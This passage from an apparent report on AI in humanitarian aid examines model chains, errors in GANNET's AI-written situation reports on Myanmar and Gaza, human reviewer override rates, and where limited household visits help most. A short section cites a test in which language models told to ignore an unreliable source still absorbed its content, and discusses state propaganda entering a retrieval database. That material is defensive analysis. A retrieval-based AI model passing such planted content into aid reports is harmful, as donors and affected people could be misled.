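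Officials also need a way to release money when the trigger has not fired. In another Bangladeshi project, a machine-learning model flagged districts where rainfall resembled the conditions before past floods. Utkar reports that it led some preparedness discussions to start several days earlier, but that rainfall records had gaps and the model was less confident when the weather was unlike any on record. Staff had to interpret its output using local knowledge of the river. If residents report a failing embankment that the model does not account for, the agency should be able to release money in response, perhaps from a small reserve so that the automatic payments stay funded.

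Overrides in this direction also need limits, because officials may favour districts with better political connections. Nor can overrides fix a threshold that is wrong in general. If a trigger misses three floods in a row, the agency should change it for everyone instead of relying on someone to notice the next flood and override the trigger.

### When one model's output feeds another

The IPC's caution would also affect a hunger trigger that pays out at phase 3. If a working group settles on 19% when the surveys suggest 22%, the trigger will not fire, even though it is working as designed. Because one percentage point could release millions of dollars, the analysts might also become more cautious or face pressure from people who want the money.

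HungerMap already forms part of a chain like this. It takes in IPC data, its forecasts inform WFP's decisions in Somalia, and WFP also uses IPC figures to plan its operations worldwide, as WFP's *Estimating the number of people in acute food insecurity* (2025) explains. An officer who sees that both the map and the IPC have flagged a district may count this as two pieces of evidence. If two systems each raised a false alarm 30% of the time, both would do so together 9% of the time if they were independent, but 30% of the time if one repeated the other. HungerMap also uses many other sources, so its case probably falls between these two, but an officer cannot judge how much weight to give the agreement without knowing what went into each system.

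Errors can also travel back along the chain. *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz, 2022) describes a hypothetical flood in which an analyst uses AI to make a flood map from satellite images, and another team uses the map in a model that plans routes for relief workers. The route model sends the workers to the wrong place, but they blame the flood map. The analyst then changes a correct map, which makes the flood model worse, so the route planners get worse data. Each team has responded sensibly to the feedback it received. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz, who worked at UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation unit, based the example on how relief teams pass information along.

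Successful aid can also distort a model's predictions. Malnutrition in Burhakaba fell after food arrived, so a model trained on the district's figures without a record of the aid could wrongly predict recovery after failed rains and high prices. The formula for refugees in Lebanon avoided a similar error by giving current aid no weight.

Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz recommend mapping the flow of information and making one person responsible for the whole chain, even if that person does not control every part. For a reviewer, the most useful result would be a short note with each forecast that lists its sources, their dates and which of them were produced by a model, including situation reports written by a language model. An officer who doubted a district's forecast could then trace it back to the last survey in which someone spoke to the people living there.

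## Myanmar, Gaza and the West Bank: reviewing AI-written crisis analysis

Before an agency plans its aid, someone usually reads a situation report, a short account of what has happened in a crisis, what people need and what help has arrived. Language models now write some of these reports. One system, GANNET SituationHub, produces regular analyses of Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, and its developer has published an account of four errors. A reviewer could have caught one by opening the cited document, but would have needed knowledge of the crisis that the text did not contain to catch the other three.

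### How GANNET turns documents into a report

Data Friendly Space (DFS), an organisation that builds analysis tools for aid agencies, runs GANNET. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation: it searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to write from. Mahanta and Johnson, in *Beyond the algorithm* (July 2026), give DFS's account of the process, which has four main steps:

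1. People choose the sources.
2. The system collects documents from those sources and tags them, for example by country.
3. It retrieves passages on a topic, and the language model combines them into a synthesis.
4. Analysts review and edit the text before publication.

Mahanta and Johnson write that humans curate every source, but also that the system ingested material automatically. These statements can both be true if people approve an outlet once and the system then collects whatever it publishes. Data Friendly Space's product page, *GANNET SituationHub*, advertises thousands of verified sources, including social media and government reports, so staff are unlikely to read every item before the model processes it. The page also says that analysts review all outputs and keep them "bias-free", but no reviewer could guarantee the absence of bias.

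The main benefit is speed. After Myanmar's earthquake in March 2025, DFS produced a profile of the affected area within a couple of hours.

### Four errors and who noticed them

| Error | Who noticed | What they needed to know | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government propaganda entered the Myanmar database | The Myanmar Information Management Unit, an outside body | Who was behind the material | Staff excluded it |
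| A citation for Myanmar led to text about Cameroon | The article does not say | What the cited document contained | Analysts refer such errors to engineers, who adjust the system |
| Reports on the Palestinian territories used politically loaded terms | The article does not say | How people on each side would read a term | Analysts edited the text, then engineers changed the prompts and sources |
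| Reports merged Gaza with the West Bank | The article does not say | How far needs in the two places differ | Engineers redesigned the system to work by governorate, a smaller administrative area |

The earthquake struck during a civil war, and the military government reportedly banned foreign media from covering the damage. False material also came from other sources, and *Disasters and Disinformation* (2025), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes misleading AI-generated content spreading widely after the disaster. The propaganda that GANNET collected had the language and layout of ordinary crisis news, so a reviewer who knew nothing about its publisher would have had little reason to doubt it.

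Mahanta and Johnson are unclear about how far the propaganda got. They first write that staff kept it out of the analysis that would inform aid decisions, but later that it "entered analytical output" before anyone caught it. Either way, the system had no means of recognising similar outlets in future.

Telling the model to disregard a bad source would be a weak safeguard. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave language models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. None did so completely. When Reuters was the reliable source, the unreliable one still influenced 29% of GPT-4o's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer models may do better, but removing the unreliable document from the database is safer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that retrieving from state media can change a model's answers about territorial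 disputes.

Excluding everything a government publishes would create a different gap. When a party to a conflict publishes a figure that matters, attributing it is usually better than deleting it. Data Friendly Space's *Myanmar Earthquake Situation Report* (2025), which analysts wrote with a related GANNET tool, gave the military government's count of 3,145 deaths beside a figure of 3,838 from local media and humanitarian assessments. Readers could see that the toll was in dispute and where each figure came from.

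### A citation to the wrong country

The Cameroon error involved a Humanitarian Action for Children document, in which UNICEF sets out the needs in one country and the money it wants to raise. GANNET cited one of these documents but took its information from a similar one for Cameroon. Mahanta and Johnson blame mistakes in how the system ingested and tagged the documents.

UNICEF's appeals follow a standard format, so a paragraph about vaccinations in one country can closely resemble a paragraph about another. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes the same problem with legal documents, where shared standard wording led search systems to select text from the wrong file. Attaching a short summary of the whole document to each passage greatly reduced these mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this on aid reports, but it would be easy to try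 labeling every passage with something like "UNICEF appeal, Cameroon".

If an analyst corrects only the sentence, the wrong tag stays in the database and can cause errors in next week's report. The analyst therefore also has to tell the engineers about the mistake.

### Politically loaded words

GANNET's early reports on the Palestinian territories repeated the vocabulary of regional media. One source might write "occupation forces" where another writes "Israeli military", and some sources call dead fighters "martyrs". A model that combines their articles can produce a biased report without stating anything false.

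After talking to aid workers in the territories, DFS also decided not to name certain organisations, to protect staff, preserve access to people in need and maintain relations with the authorities in control. The documents GANNET searched contained none of these concerns, but the aid workers knew about them because they would have to pass the checkpoints after publication.

This correction differs from the others because it made the reports less informative. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that such restrictions make descriptions less accurate, and that no system can resolve the conflict between avoiding harm and reporting truthfully. But a reader who doesn't know about the restriction may assume from a missing name that responsibility is unknown. DFS could publish the general rule with each report without naming anyone.

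### How a merged summary can misdirect aid

A GANNET report, like any summary that managers plan from, can affect who gets help without scoring anyone. Zineb Bhaby, who leads AI work at the Norwegian Refugee Council, wrote for IFHV, a German research institute, that tools such as GANNET help organisations identify where help is needed most. *Human Intelligence Powered by AI*, on the website of GANNET's developer, Data Friendly Space, quotes the country director of the charity Welthungerhilfe calling GANNET very useful in building the charity's earthquake response in Myanmar. Although this is a testimonial, it shows an agency using the tool to plan aid.

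Suppose two areas have a million people each, and 800,000 need food in one but only 200,000 in the other. A report that merged the two areas would correctly state that half the population needs food. An agency with 500,000 rations might follow that report and send 250,000 to each area, leaving 550,000 people without food in the first and 50,000 spare rations in the second.

The kind of help needed can differ too. OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 19 June described hospitals in Gaza that might have to suspend more than 520 procedures for lack of disinfectant. In the West Bank, movement restrictions sometimes forced ambulance crews to carry patients on foot. "Health services face severe constraints" would be true of both places, but it would omit that the hospitals need disinfectant and the ambulance crews need to be able to move freely.

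By February 2026, Data Friendly Space's *Occupied Palestinian Territories (OPT) Crisis Situation Analysis* (2026) had separate paragraphs for Gaza and the West Bank. Breaking the analysis down by governorate should also reveal differences within Gaza, where OCHA counted 56 health facilities offering rehabilitation, only two of them in North Gaza.

A redesign of this kind cannot recover needs that nobody reported. About 40% of a document collection that DFS supplied to researchers came from ReliefWeb, OCHA's public library of humanitarian reports. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that analysis built on ReliefWeb can reflect its uneven geographic coverage and the incentives of the organisations that write for it. An agency seeking funds has reason to describe the places where it already works. ReliefWeb also publishes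 GANNET's own reports, so the system could cite its own output unless engineers filter it out.

### Mistakes in reports that DFS published

Mahanta and Johnson chose which failures to describe and give no error rate and no comparison with reports written without AI. Readers can partly check their account against DFS's published reports.

The summary of Data Friendly Space's *Occupied Palestinian Territories (oPt) Crisis Situation Analysis* (2026) for 15–21 June 2026 described Gaza as under "a complete blockade that has now entered its eighth week". It said bombardment had resumed when a pause collapsed in March 2025, so the passage fits spring 2025, more than a year earlier. According to OCHA, the UN and its partners unloaded about 23,760 pallets of aid at Gaza's Kerem Shalom crossing in the first half of June 2026. Supplies were far too low, but the crossing was open. A donor who believed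 the summary could have concluded that paying for another shipment was pointless.

The full report attached to the summary may have been more accurate. It is unclear whether the system retrieved an old passage or a person reused old text. Either way, checking the date of the blockade would have exposed the mistake.

Other summaries had hardly changed from one report to the next. Data Friendly Space's *Occupied Palestinian Territory (oPt) Situation Analysis* (2026) for the week ending 2 August opened with the same words about "severe food insecurity" as the February report. OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026) of 31 July had already noted that food insecurity in Gaza had eased, although needs remained high and falling aid could reverse the improvement. The repeated wording was still defensible, but it did not show that food insecurity had eased.

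Data Friendly Space repeated the summary from its *Myanmar Crisis Situation Analysis* (2026) for 2–8 February word for word in the following week's report. The summary contained no figures and named no town or region, so it gave a reviewer almost nothing to check. Both reports carried a statement that they had undergone "human-in-the-loop verification".

The 2025 earthquake report, which DFS's experts had also reviewed, three times cites a UNICEF document dated 31 February. It also dates a newspaper article about the earthquake to May 2024, almost 11 months before the earthquake. These errors probably harmed nobody, and a person may have made them rather than the AI. One of the report's Reuters links carries a ChatGPT tag, which suggests that someone on the team searched outside GANNET, where the system's controls on sources do not apply.

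These examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and reports written entirely by people also contain mistakes. But the examples show that the promised human review missed some errors that a reader can find by comparing dates.

### Independent tests of AI-written analysis

The closest thing to an error rate comes from a study of a similar system. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) used 1,117 documents about 13 crises to generate questions, answers with citations, and summaries. DFS, GANNET's developer, supplied the documents and one of the five experts who judged the finished reports, so the study is not fully independent.

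Annotators checked 983 claims in 130 answers against their cited sources. The sources fully supported 76% of the claims and partly supported another 6%. The share with no support is 13% in the paper's text, but subtracting the other two figures from 100% leaves about 18%. About three claims in a page of 20 would lack support. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, and current models are much stronger, so the rate of unsupported claims today is probably lower.

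Even a perfect score on this test would not rule out most of GANNET's failures. An accurate summary of propaganda would pass, as would a correct average for Gaza and the West Bank combined, because their sources fully support them. Of the four errors, only the Cameroon passage would clearly fail.

*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) tested for missing information. Kumar had two DeepSeek models write 261 reports on five disasters from English-language tweets, and compared them with 121 professional reports. Other language models scored each report on how well it covered 15 subjects, such as casualties, shelter and funding. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best group of AI reports averaged 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports averaged 0.821, a difference easily explained by chance. A second scoring model scored the professional reports higher.

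The AI reports were much less complete in their figures, reproducing only 5 to 11% of the numbers in official reports from the same day across the three main disasters. They also stated their date and issuing organisation less often than professional reports did. Kumar advises reviewers to check a draft's figures, dates and sources, because the presence of every expected heading is little evidence of its quality.

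GANNET draws on humanitarian reports as well as social media, so it should miss fewer official figures. Most of the missing numbers in Kumar's test were not in the tweets, so a better model could not have found them. In such cases, giving the system better sources would help more than asking an analyst to polish the draft.

Some evidence also favours AI. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models to identify the main need in 150 invented interviews with refugees. Several were about as reliable as experienced human coders. But models varied in how well they recognised concerns about safety and discrimination, and needs that people expressed indirectly. For example, a woman who describes being turned away from a clinic may be reporting discrimination, but a model could file her answer under medical care.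 The study comes partly from KoboToolbox, which has an interest in the result because it has built AI coding into its own platform, though it published the results for all 46 models, including the poor ones.

### Giving the most attention to the riskiest claims

DFS's analysts and engineers review reports together before publication, often with local aid workers. Analysts know the crisis and engineers know why the system produced a particular sentence, so they can decide whether an edit is enough. Staff also record repeated errors and look for their causes. Mahanta and Johnson argue that organisations should treat overrides as chances to learn, and that reviews will be worse where staff are discouraged from disagreeing with the system. They add that people are responsible as long as they make the final decision, though this legal claim is contested.

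Their most useful idea for a small team is tiered review, which means checking a text more thoroughly when more depends on it. Background information might get a quick look for obvious errors, while analysis that directly informs aid allocation gets a detailed review. This is sensible because an analyst who has to give every text the same scrutiny will probably review them all poorly.

It is hard to know in advance what a report will affect. DFS publishes its summaries for "decision-makers, field teams, and donors" and cannot know which paragraph a donor will use. Someone may cancel a shipment because of a sentence about a blockade that had looked like background.

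Setting the level of review claim by claim would be safer. Marston and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with the most oversight for categories where a mistake would do the most harm. For a situation report, an analyst could open the source for every casualty figure and every statement about whether aid can get in, and check its date and place. Someone who knows the area could then check the draft for missing places and doubtful publishers, which a citation check would not reveal.

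DFS could also measure whether this works by having analysts fully check a random sample of published claims each month, including claims from reports that had received only a quick look, and do the same for reports written without AI. A log of overrides contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many got through.

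## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

If researchers know which recommendations were wrong, they can count how many mistakes reviewers catch and how many they miss. They have found that some reviewers could tell good recommendations from bad ones, while others made the decisions worse. Whether review helps depends on how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations, how often they reject right ones, and how accurate the machine is.

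### How a review can add errors

A reviewer's performance depends on the share of wrong recommendations they accept and the share of right ones they reject. Over-reliance raises the first share, and algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, raises the second.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations about whether families qualify for aid, and 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 of these and accepts the other 60. The reviewer also rejects 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, which creates 45 new mistakes. The final decisions contain 105 mistakes, five more than if nobody had reviewed them.

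Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches, and f the share of right ones the reviewer rejects. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f, or c / f > (1 − e) / e.

When 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one to reduce the total number of errors. The reviewer in the example rejects 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, so is only eight times as likely. Rejecting 4% of the right recommendations instead of 5% would reduce the total to 96 errors. Catching 49% of the wrong ones instead of 40% would have the same effect.

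The same reviewer can improve a poor model's decisions and spoil a good one's:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Mistakes caught | Mistakes added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | about 48 | about 78 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 300 | 120 | 35 | 215 |

An agency that installs a more accurate model should test its human review again, because reviewers who used to improve decisions may now make them worse.

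Put more simply, review of yes-or-no decisions reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 40 of the reviewer's 85 overrides were right, which is less than half. An agency can estimate this share without knowing the model's overall error rate, by visiting a random sample of the families whose recommendations staff overrode. Those visits would not show how many wrong recommendations staff accepted.

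Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally bad. An agency that considers it worse to leave out a hungry family than to include a comfortable one could reasonably prefer 105 mostly minor errors to 100 serious ones. If the number of places is fixed, adding one family means removing another, so the agency has to judge the two changes together.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty risk score

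A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how experienced staff responded to wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that used government records about the family to score most reports from 1 to 20. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, but staff could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

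The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Hotline staff were good at finding cases that the faulty system had scored too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests that the staff had identified families who needed help.

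The reviewers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory label, and 57% of the reports given that label by mistake. So they rejected 43% of the wrong labels, but also many of the right ones. Assuming that every rejection of a right label was a mistake, the overrides would have reduced errors only if about 40% or more of the labels were wrong.

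That calculation is probably too harsh, because an investigation was not necessarily the right choice even when the label was correct. The family might have been investigated recently, or the caller's account might have been reassuring. The study shows that staff could partly distinguish wrong scores from right ones, but it cannot show whether their overrides reduced harm overall.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged each displayed score against the score the model would have given with correct data, rather than against what was happening to the child. Staff who corrected a false zero might still miss a danger that the model would miss even with perfect records. They could also have made the correction without knowing the score was faulty, by giving more weight to the call.

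De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which still contained the correct information. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. An aid officer who has a family's full file and can phone the family is in a similar position, but Togo's ministry received only a list of phone numbers.

The tool also seems to have been useful. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes could have contributed, but the drop is a reason not to assume that staff would have done better without the score.

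### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to a prediction because an algorithm made it. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They showed no sign of giving the algorithm's prediction more weight than the expert's. They could still have relied too much on both kinds of prediction, in which case replacing the algorithm with an expert would not have helped.

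A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This tendency to accept advice more readily when it matches a stereotype is called selective adherence. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It ran soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually careful.

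An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose a model wrongly leaves out 50 families from each of two ethnic groups. A reviewer who restores 30 families from one group and 10 from the other has caught 40% of the mistakes, the same share as in the first example. But 40 families in the second group are still wrongly without aid, compared with 20 in the first group. An agency would have to measure each group's catch rate separately to see the difference.

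The pattern does not appear everywhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the launch in Allegheny County. But *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

### Crisis analysts who noticed a problem but did not fix it

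An exercise in The Hague in January 2020 came closer to aid work, though it involved no algorithm. Twenty-one experienced crisis analysts and decision-makers and three students formed three groups, each responsible for one country in a fictional epidemic modelled on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

The organisers had split the data so that no analyst had the full count for the worst-hit district. In one country, that district had 310 cases, but an analyst with only the first month's figures would have seen five. The group's analysts could find the full count by combining their files. They had two and a half hours to prepare maps and tables for the decision-makers, who would then have an hour to place treatment centres.

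All three groups of analysts noticed that their files differed, but none combined them properly. Each group used one member's incomplete data, partly because the deadline was approaching. When decision-makers asked whether the figures were reliable, the analysts admitted there were problems, but nobody insisted on fixing them. One decision-maker remarked that "indecision kills". The groups then placed their treatment centres using the incomplete counts.

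Afterwards, participants could request further datasets. On average they chose 2.9 that supported their earlier decision and 1.8 that contradicted it. This is confirmation bias, a preference for information that agrees with what someone already believes.

Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, tested similar tendencies online with 21 crisis experts, 50 government and charity workers and 460 members of the public. The experts chose slightly more opposing than supporting information, although the difference could easily be due to chance. They still considered themselves less biased than other people across eight biases, including automation bias.

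Paulus and colleagues conclude that the experts were the least biased group, but their figures do not support this for every task. In one task, participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Nine of 12 experts chose the certain outcome when the options described lives saved, but only two of nine did when they described lives lost. That is a difference of 53 percentage points, compared with 20 points for the public. The sample is too small to show that experts are more easily swayed by wording than the public, but the result is poor evidence that they are less easily swayed.

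These experiments cannot show how often aid workers would accept a wrong score. But the exercise in The Hague does show that noticing a problem is not enough to correct it, because a reviewer who doubts a list but approves it anyway leaves in the same errors as one who never looked at it.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. The central assumption in these policies is that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that most evidence contradicts it. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail.

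Promising human review can also make a bad tool seem acceptable. An agency that would otherwise have to fix or abandon an unreliable model can say that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

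Green says that if an agency expects staff to override a model regularly because it is inaccurate, the agency should improve the model or stop using it. The same argument applies to the statement that humans verified GANNET's Myanmar reports, which might lead readers to trust the reports too much.

The evidence from Allegheny County partly counters the case against reviewers, and Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many errors. Some of the evidence against reviewers is also disputable. A judge who rejects a recommendation may be considering something the score leaves out, so disagreeing with the score is not always an error. This defence does not work for judges who treat Black and white defendants differently at the same score.

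Review can also be worth keeping in case the system breaks down. The reviewer in the first example adds five errors in a normal round of 1,000 recommendations. Suppose a database fault makes 500 recommendations wrong. If the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the final decisions contain 325 errors, 175 fewer than without review. Over many rounds, review would reduce total errors if such a fault occurred in more than one round out of 36. But years of working with a reliable model might make reviewers less attentive, and an automatic check for unexpected zeros could be cheaper and catch the fault sooner.

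Green does not want governments to remove people from decisions altogether. The proposal would require a government agency to publish evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. An aid agency could also test its reviewers in advance, but refugees cannot vote out the leaders of a UN agency that ignores their objections.

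Even reviewers who caught every mistake would not answer all of Green's criticism. In Jordan, they would still have applied the rule that leaves out a woman's foreign children. Their accuracy could also have made the rule harder to challenge by making the system look more trustworthy.

### What changes the rates

An officer who has to approve 3,000 names in four hours has less than five seconds for each. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes a recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust as they think. With less time, they may stop adjusting sooner and stay closer to the machine's answer. They would then accept more wrong recommendations but also reject fewer right ones, so if the model is very accurate, a rushed review might do less damage than a slow one.

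Time pressure does not always have this effect. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which concerns pathologists working with AI, cites research in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure. An aid officer who already distrusts the model might therefore reject more of its recommendations when rushed. However, a similar study of software testers found no significant increase in confirmation bias.

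Green cites evidence that explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. In one experiment this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The Allegheny tool gave no explanation and did not show the data behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. It would make sense for an aid agency to test showing reviewers the facts in a family's file, with their dates and sources, before adding a written justification of the score.

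Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation seems more promising. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. An aid officer could read a field worker's notes, record whether the family appears to qualify, and only then see the score. This takes longer, and it works only if the officer has information other than the score.

The score can also change what reviewers pay attention to. In simulated court decisions, judges, law students and other participants gave more weight to a defendant's risk after seeing a risk score. Similarly, an officer who sees an estimate of a family's spending might pay less attention to a threat to its safety. In the research Green reviews, training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Letting new staff decide some cases without a score may also help, since the Allegheny staff had learned the work that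 way.

Agencies can also make overriding harder, for example by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, staff declined about a third of the investigations labelled mandatory, even though they needed approval to do so. Such a rule helps only if it prevents more wrong overrides than right ones. If requiring a written reason halved both kinds in the first example, the total would fall from 105 errors to between 102 and 103, still worse than no review. If it prevented 30 of the 45 wrong overrides and only 10 of the 40 right ones, the total would fall to 85. Green includes written reasons and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

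### Testing reviewers in aid work

The evidence about how people respond to algorithms comes mainly from child welfare, courts, policing and laboratory tasks. It suggests possible causes of error, but an aid agency can't assume the same percentages will apply to its own work. An officer who can phone a family is more likely to catch a mistake than one who sees only a score, and an officer with a fixed number of places may reject a good recommendation because there is no money.

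Some newer research concerns people closer to crisis work. Behl, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Grass is always dark(er) on the other side*, interviewed humanitarian professionals about the possible harms of AI in supply chains, but did not measure how often staff accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion between the United States Military Academy and the general public. Military training prepares people somewhat for decisions under pressure, but not for checking whether a debt is missing from a widow's file.

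Current language models make local tests more important. A model that makes fewer mistakes raises the standard a reviewer has to meet, as the first table shows. Language models can also write persuasive reasons for wrong answers, which might make the problem with explanations worse.

An agency could test whether its staff catch wrong recommendations by using past cases in which home visits had established the family's circumstances. No family would lose aid because of the experiment. The agency would give staff a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with the records and time they normally have, and count how many of each they rejected. The wrong recommendations should include different kinds of mistake, such as a false entry, an outdated fact and a relevant fact missing from the formula, because staff who catch one kind may miss another.

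The test would need to be fairly large. With 100 wrong and 400 right recommendations, a measured catch rate of 40% could be off by about 10 percentage points by chance, and a false rejection rate of 5% by about 2 points. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the reviewer in the first example helps or harms, so the agency would need more cases, particularly ones in which the machine is right.

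## Landmine clearance in Colombia: where limited human checks do most good

An agency that can visit only 200 of 1,000 households should choose those with scores near the cut-off for aid, according to a mathematical result from May 2026. Visits to the highest-scoring households, which are already about to receive aid, would mostly confirm the scores. In a simulation on Colombian landmine records, checking cases near the cut-off nearly doubled the number of contaminated areas that a limited programme would have reached. The result assumes that a check reveals the truth, which Colombian deminers have found hard to achieve.

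### Why a perfect score still leaves mistakes

Suppose 100 families have the same kind of roof, the same number of goats and the same number of children, and 60 of them are poor. Some of the other 40 receive money from a relative abroad, but the data don't show this. The best possible model gives all 100 families a 0.6 risk of being poor, because nothing in the data separates them. An agency that trusts this score and serves all 100 gives 40 places to families that don't need them.

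Statisticians call this aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. More training data or a better algorithm cannot remove it if the model still has the same facts about each family. It differs from a model error, such as giving these families a risk of 0.3. A visit can resolve the uncertainty because the visitor learns something new about the family.

In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) work out where a fixed number of visits does the most good. They assume that the scores are the best possible, that each household is either in need or not, and that a visit always reveals which. The agency serves every visited household found to be in need, then gives the remaining places to the unvisited households with the highest risk.

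### Which households to visit

Under the best plan, the highest-ranked households receive aid without a visit. The agency visits the next group and gives aid to those in need. The remaining households get neither a visit nor aid.

An agency should serve the riskiest households without visiting them, because a visit would probably confirm their need and free no place for anyone else. Suppose two households have a 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of being in need, and the agency will serve one unseen and visit the other, serving it only if the visitor finds need. Either choice reaches 1.5 needy households on average, but visiting the first uses an average of 1.9 places, while visiting the second uses only 1.6. The agency can give the places it saves to someone else. Visits far down the ranking also do little good, because they seldom find need, and finding none frees no place when the household would not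 have received aid anyway.

Two budget equations fix the ends of the band of households to visit. Let l and u be the lowest and highest risks in the band, m the average risk inside it, and F(r) the share of all households with a risk of r or less. If the agency can visit a share v of households and serve a share b, then

F(u) − F(l) = v

v × m + 1 − F(u) = b.

The first equation makes the band as large as the visiting budget allows. The second ensures that the needy households inside the band and all the households above it fill the available places.

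Suppose the risks of 1,000 households run evenly from 0 to 1, so 500 households are in need, and the agency has 350 places and 200 visits. With evenly spread risks, the equations give

u = (1 − b − v²/2) / (1 − v) = (1 − 0.35 − 0.02) / 0.8 = 0.7875,

and l is 0.2 lower, at 0.5875. For less regular scores, a computer can guess the average risk in the band, calculate where the band would fall, and repeat with the new average until it stops changing.

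Without visits, the agency would serve everyone above the 0.65 cut-off and reach about 289 needy households. Visits raise that number to about 327. Visitors find about 39 households above the cut-off that are not in need, and the agency gives their places to about 39 needy households that visitors find below it.

Using the same 200 visits in other ways would help less:

| Households visited | Needy households reached with 350 places |
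|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| The 200 with the highest risk | 302 |
| 200 at random | 311 |
| The 200 just below the old cut-off | 321 |
| 200 centred on the old cut-off | 326 |
| The best band, 0.5875 to 0.7875 | 327 |

If the agency visits only households below the old cut-off, each needy household it finds there takes a place from one above the cut-off. Households with risks between 0.65 and 0.76 then get neither aid nor a visit, even though they are more likely to be in need than any household the agency visits.

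The first 100 well-placed visits reach 21 more needy households, and the next 100 reach about 18 more. Even the best plan leaves out 173 needy households, all with risks below 0.5875. The agency has 350 places for 500 households in need, so it would have to leave out at least 150.

Visits also help more when the scores are less informative. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues simulated populations in which the agency had places for 35% of households and could visit the same share. Visits added practically nothing when the model could separate needy households from the rest almost perfectly. When every household had a risk of 0.5, which made the ranking useless, visits raised the share of places that went to needy households from 50% to 75%.

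### When a visit is worth its cost

The worked example treats the visits as free, but an agency usually has to pay for them from the same budget as the aid. Suppose a visit costs K, the aid costs A, and a household has a risk of p. Serving it unseen costs A. Visiting first costs K, plus A if the household turns out to be in need, which is K + p × A on average. Both approaches are equally likely to get aid to a needy household, so visiting first is better value when

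K + p × A < A, or p < 1 − K / A.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues prove that this comparison gives the right dividing line for the whole programme. If a visit costs $20 and the aid costs $100, the agency should give aid without a visit to households with a risk above 0.8, and start its visits with those just below that. The line does not depend on how many households are poor or how the scores are distributed.

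With $35,000 and the same 1,000 households, the agency could aid 350 without visiting any, and 289 of them would be in need. Under the cost rule, it would aid the 200 households above 0.8 without a visit and visit about 163 below that threshold. The visits would cost about $3,300, leaving enough to aid 317 households in total, of which about 297 would be in need. That is eight or nine more than without visits, compared with a gain of 39 if visits were free.

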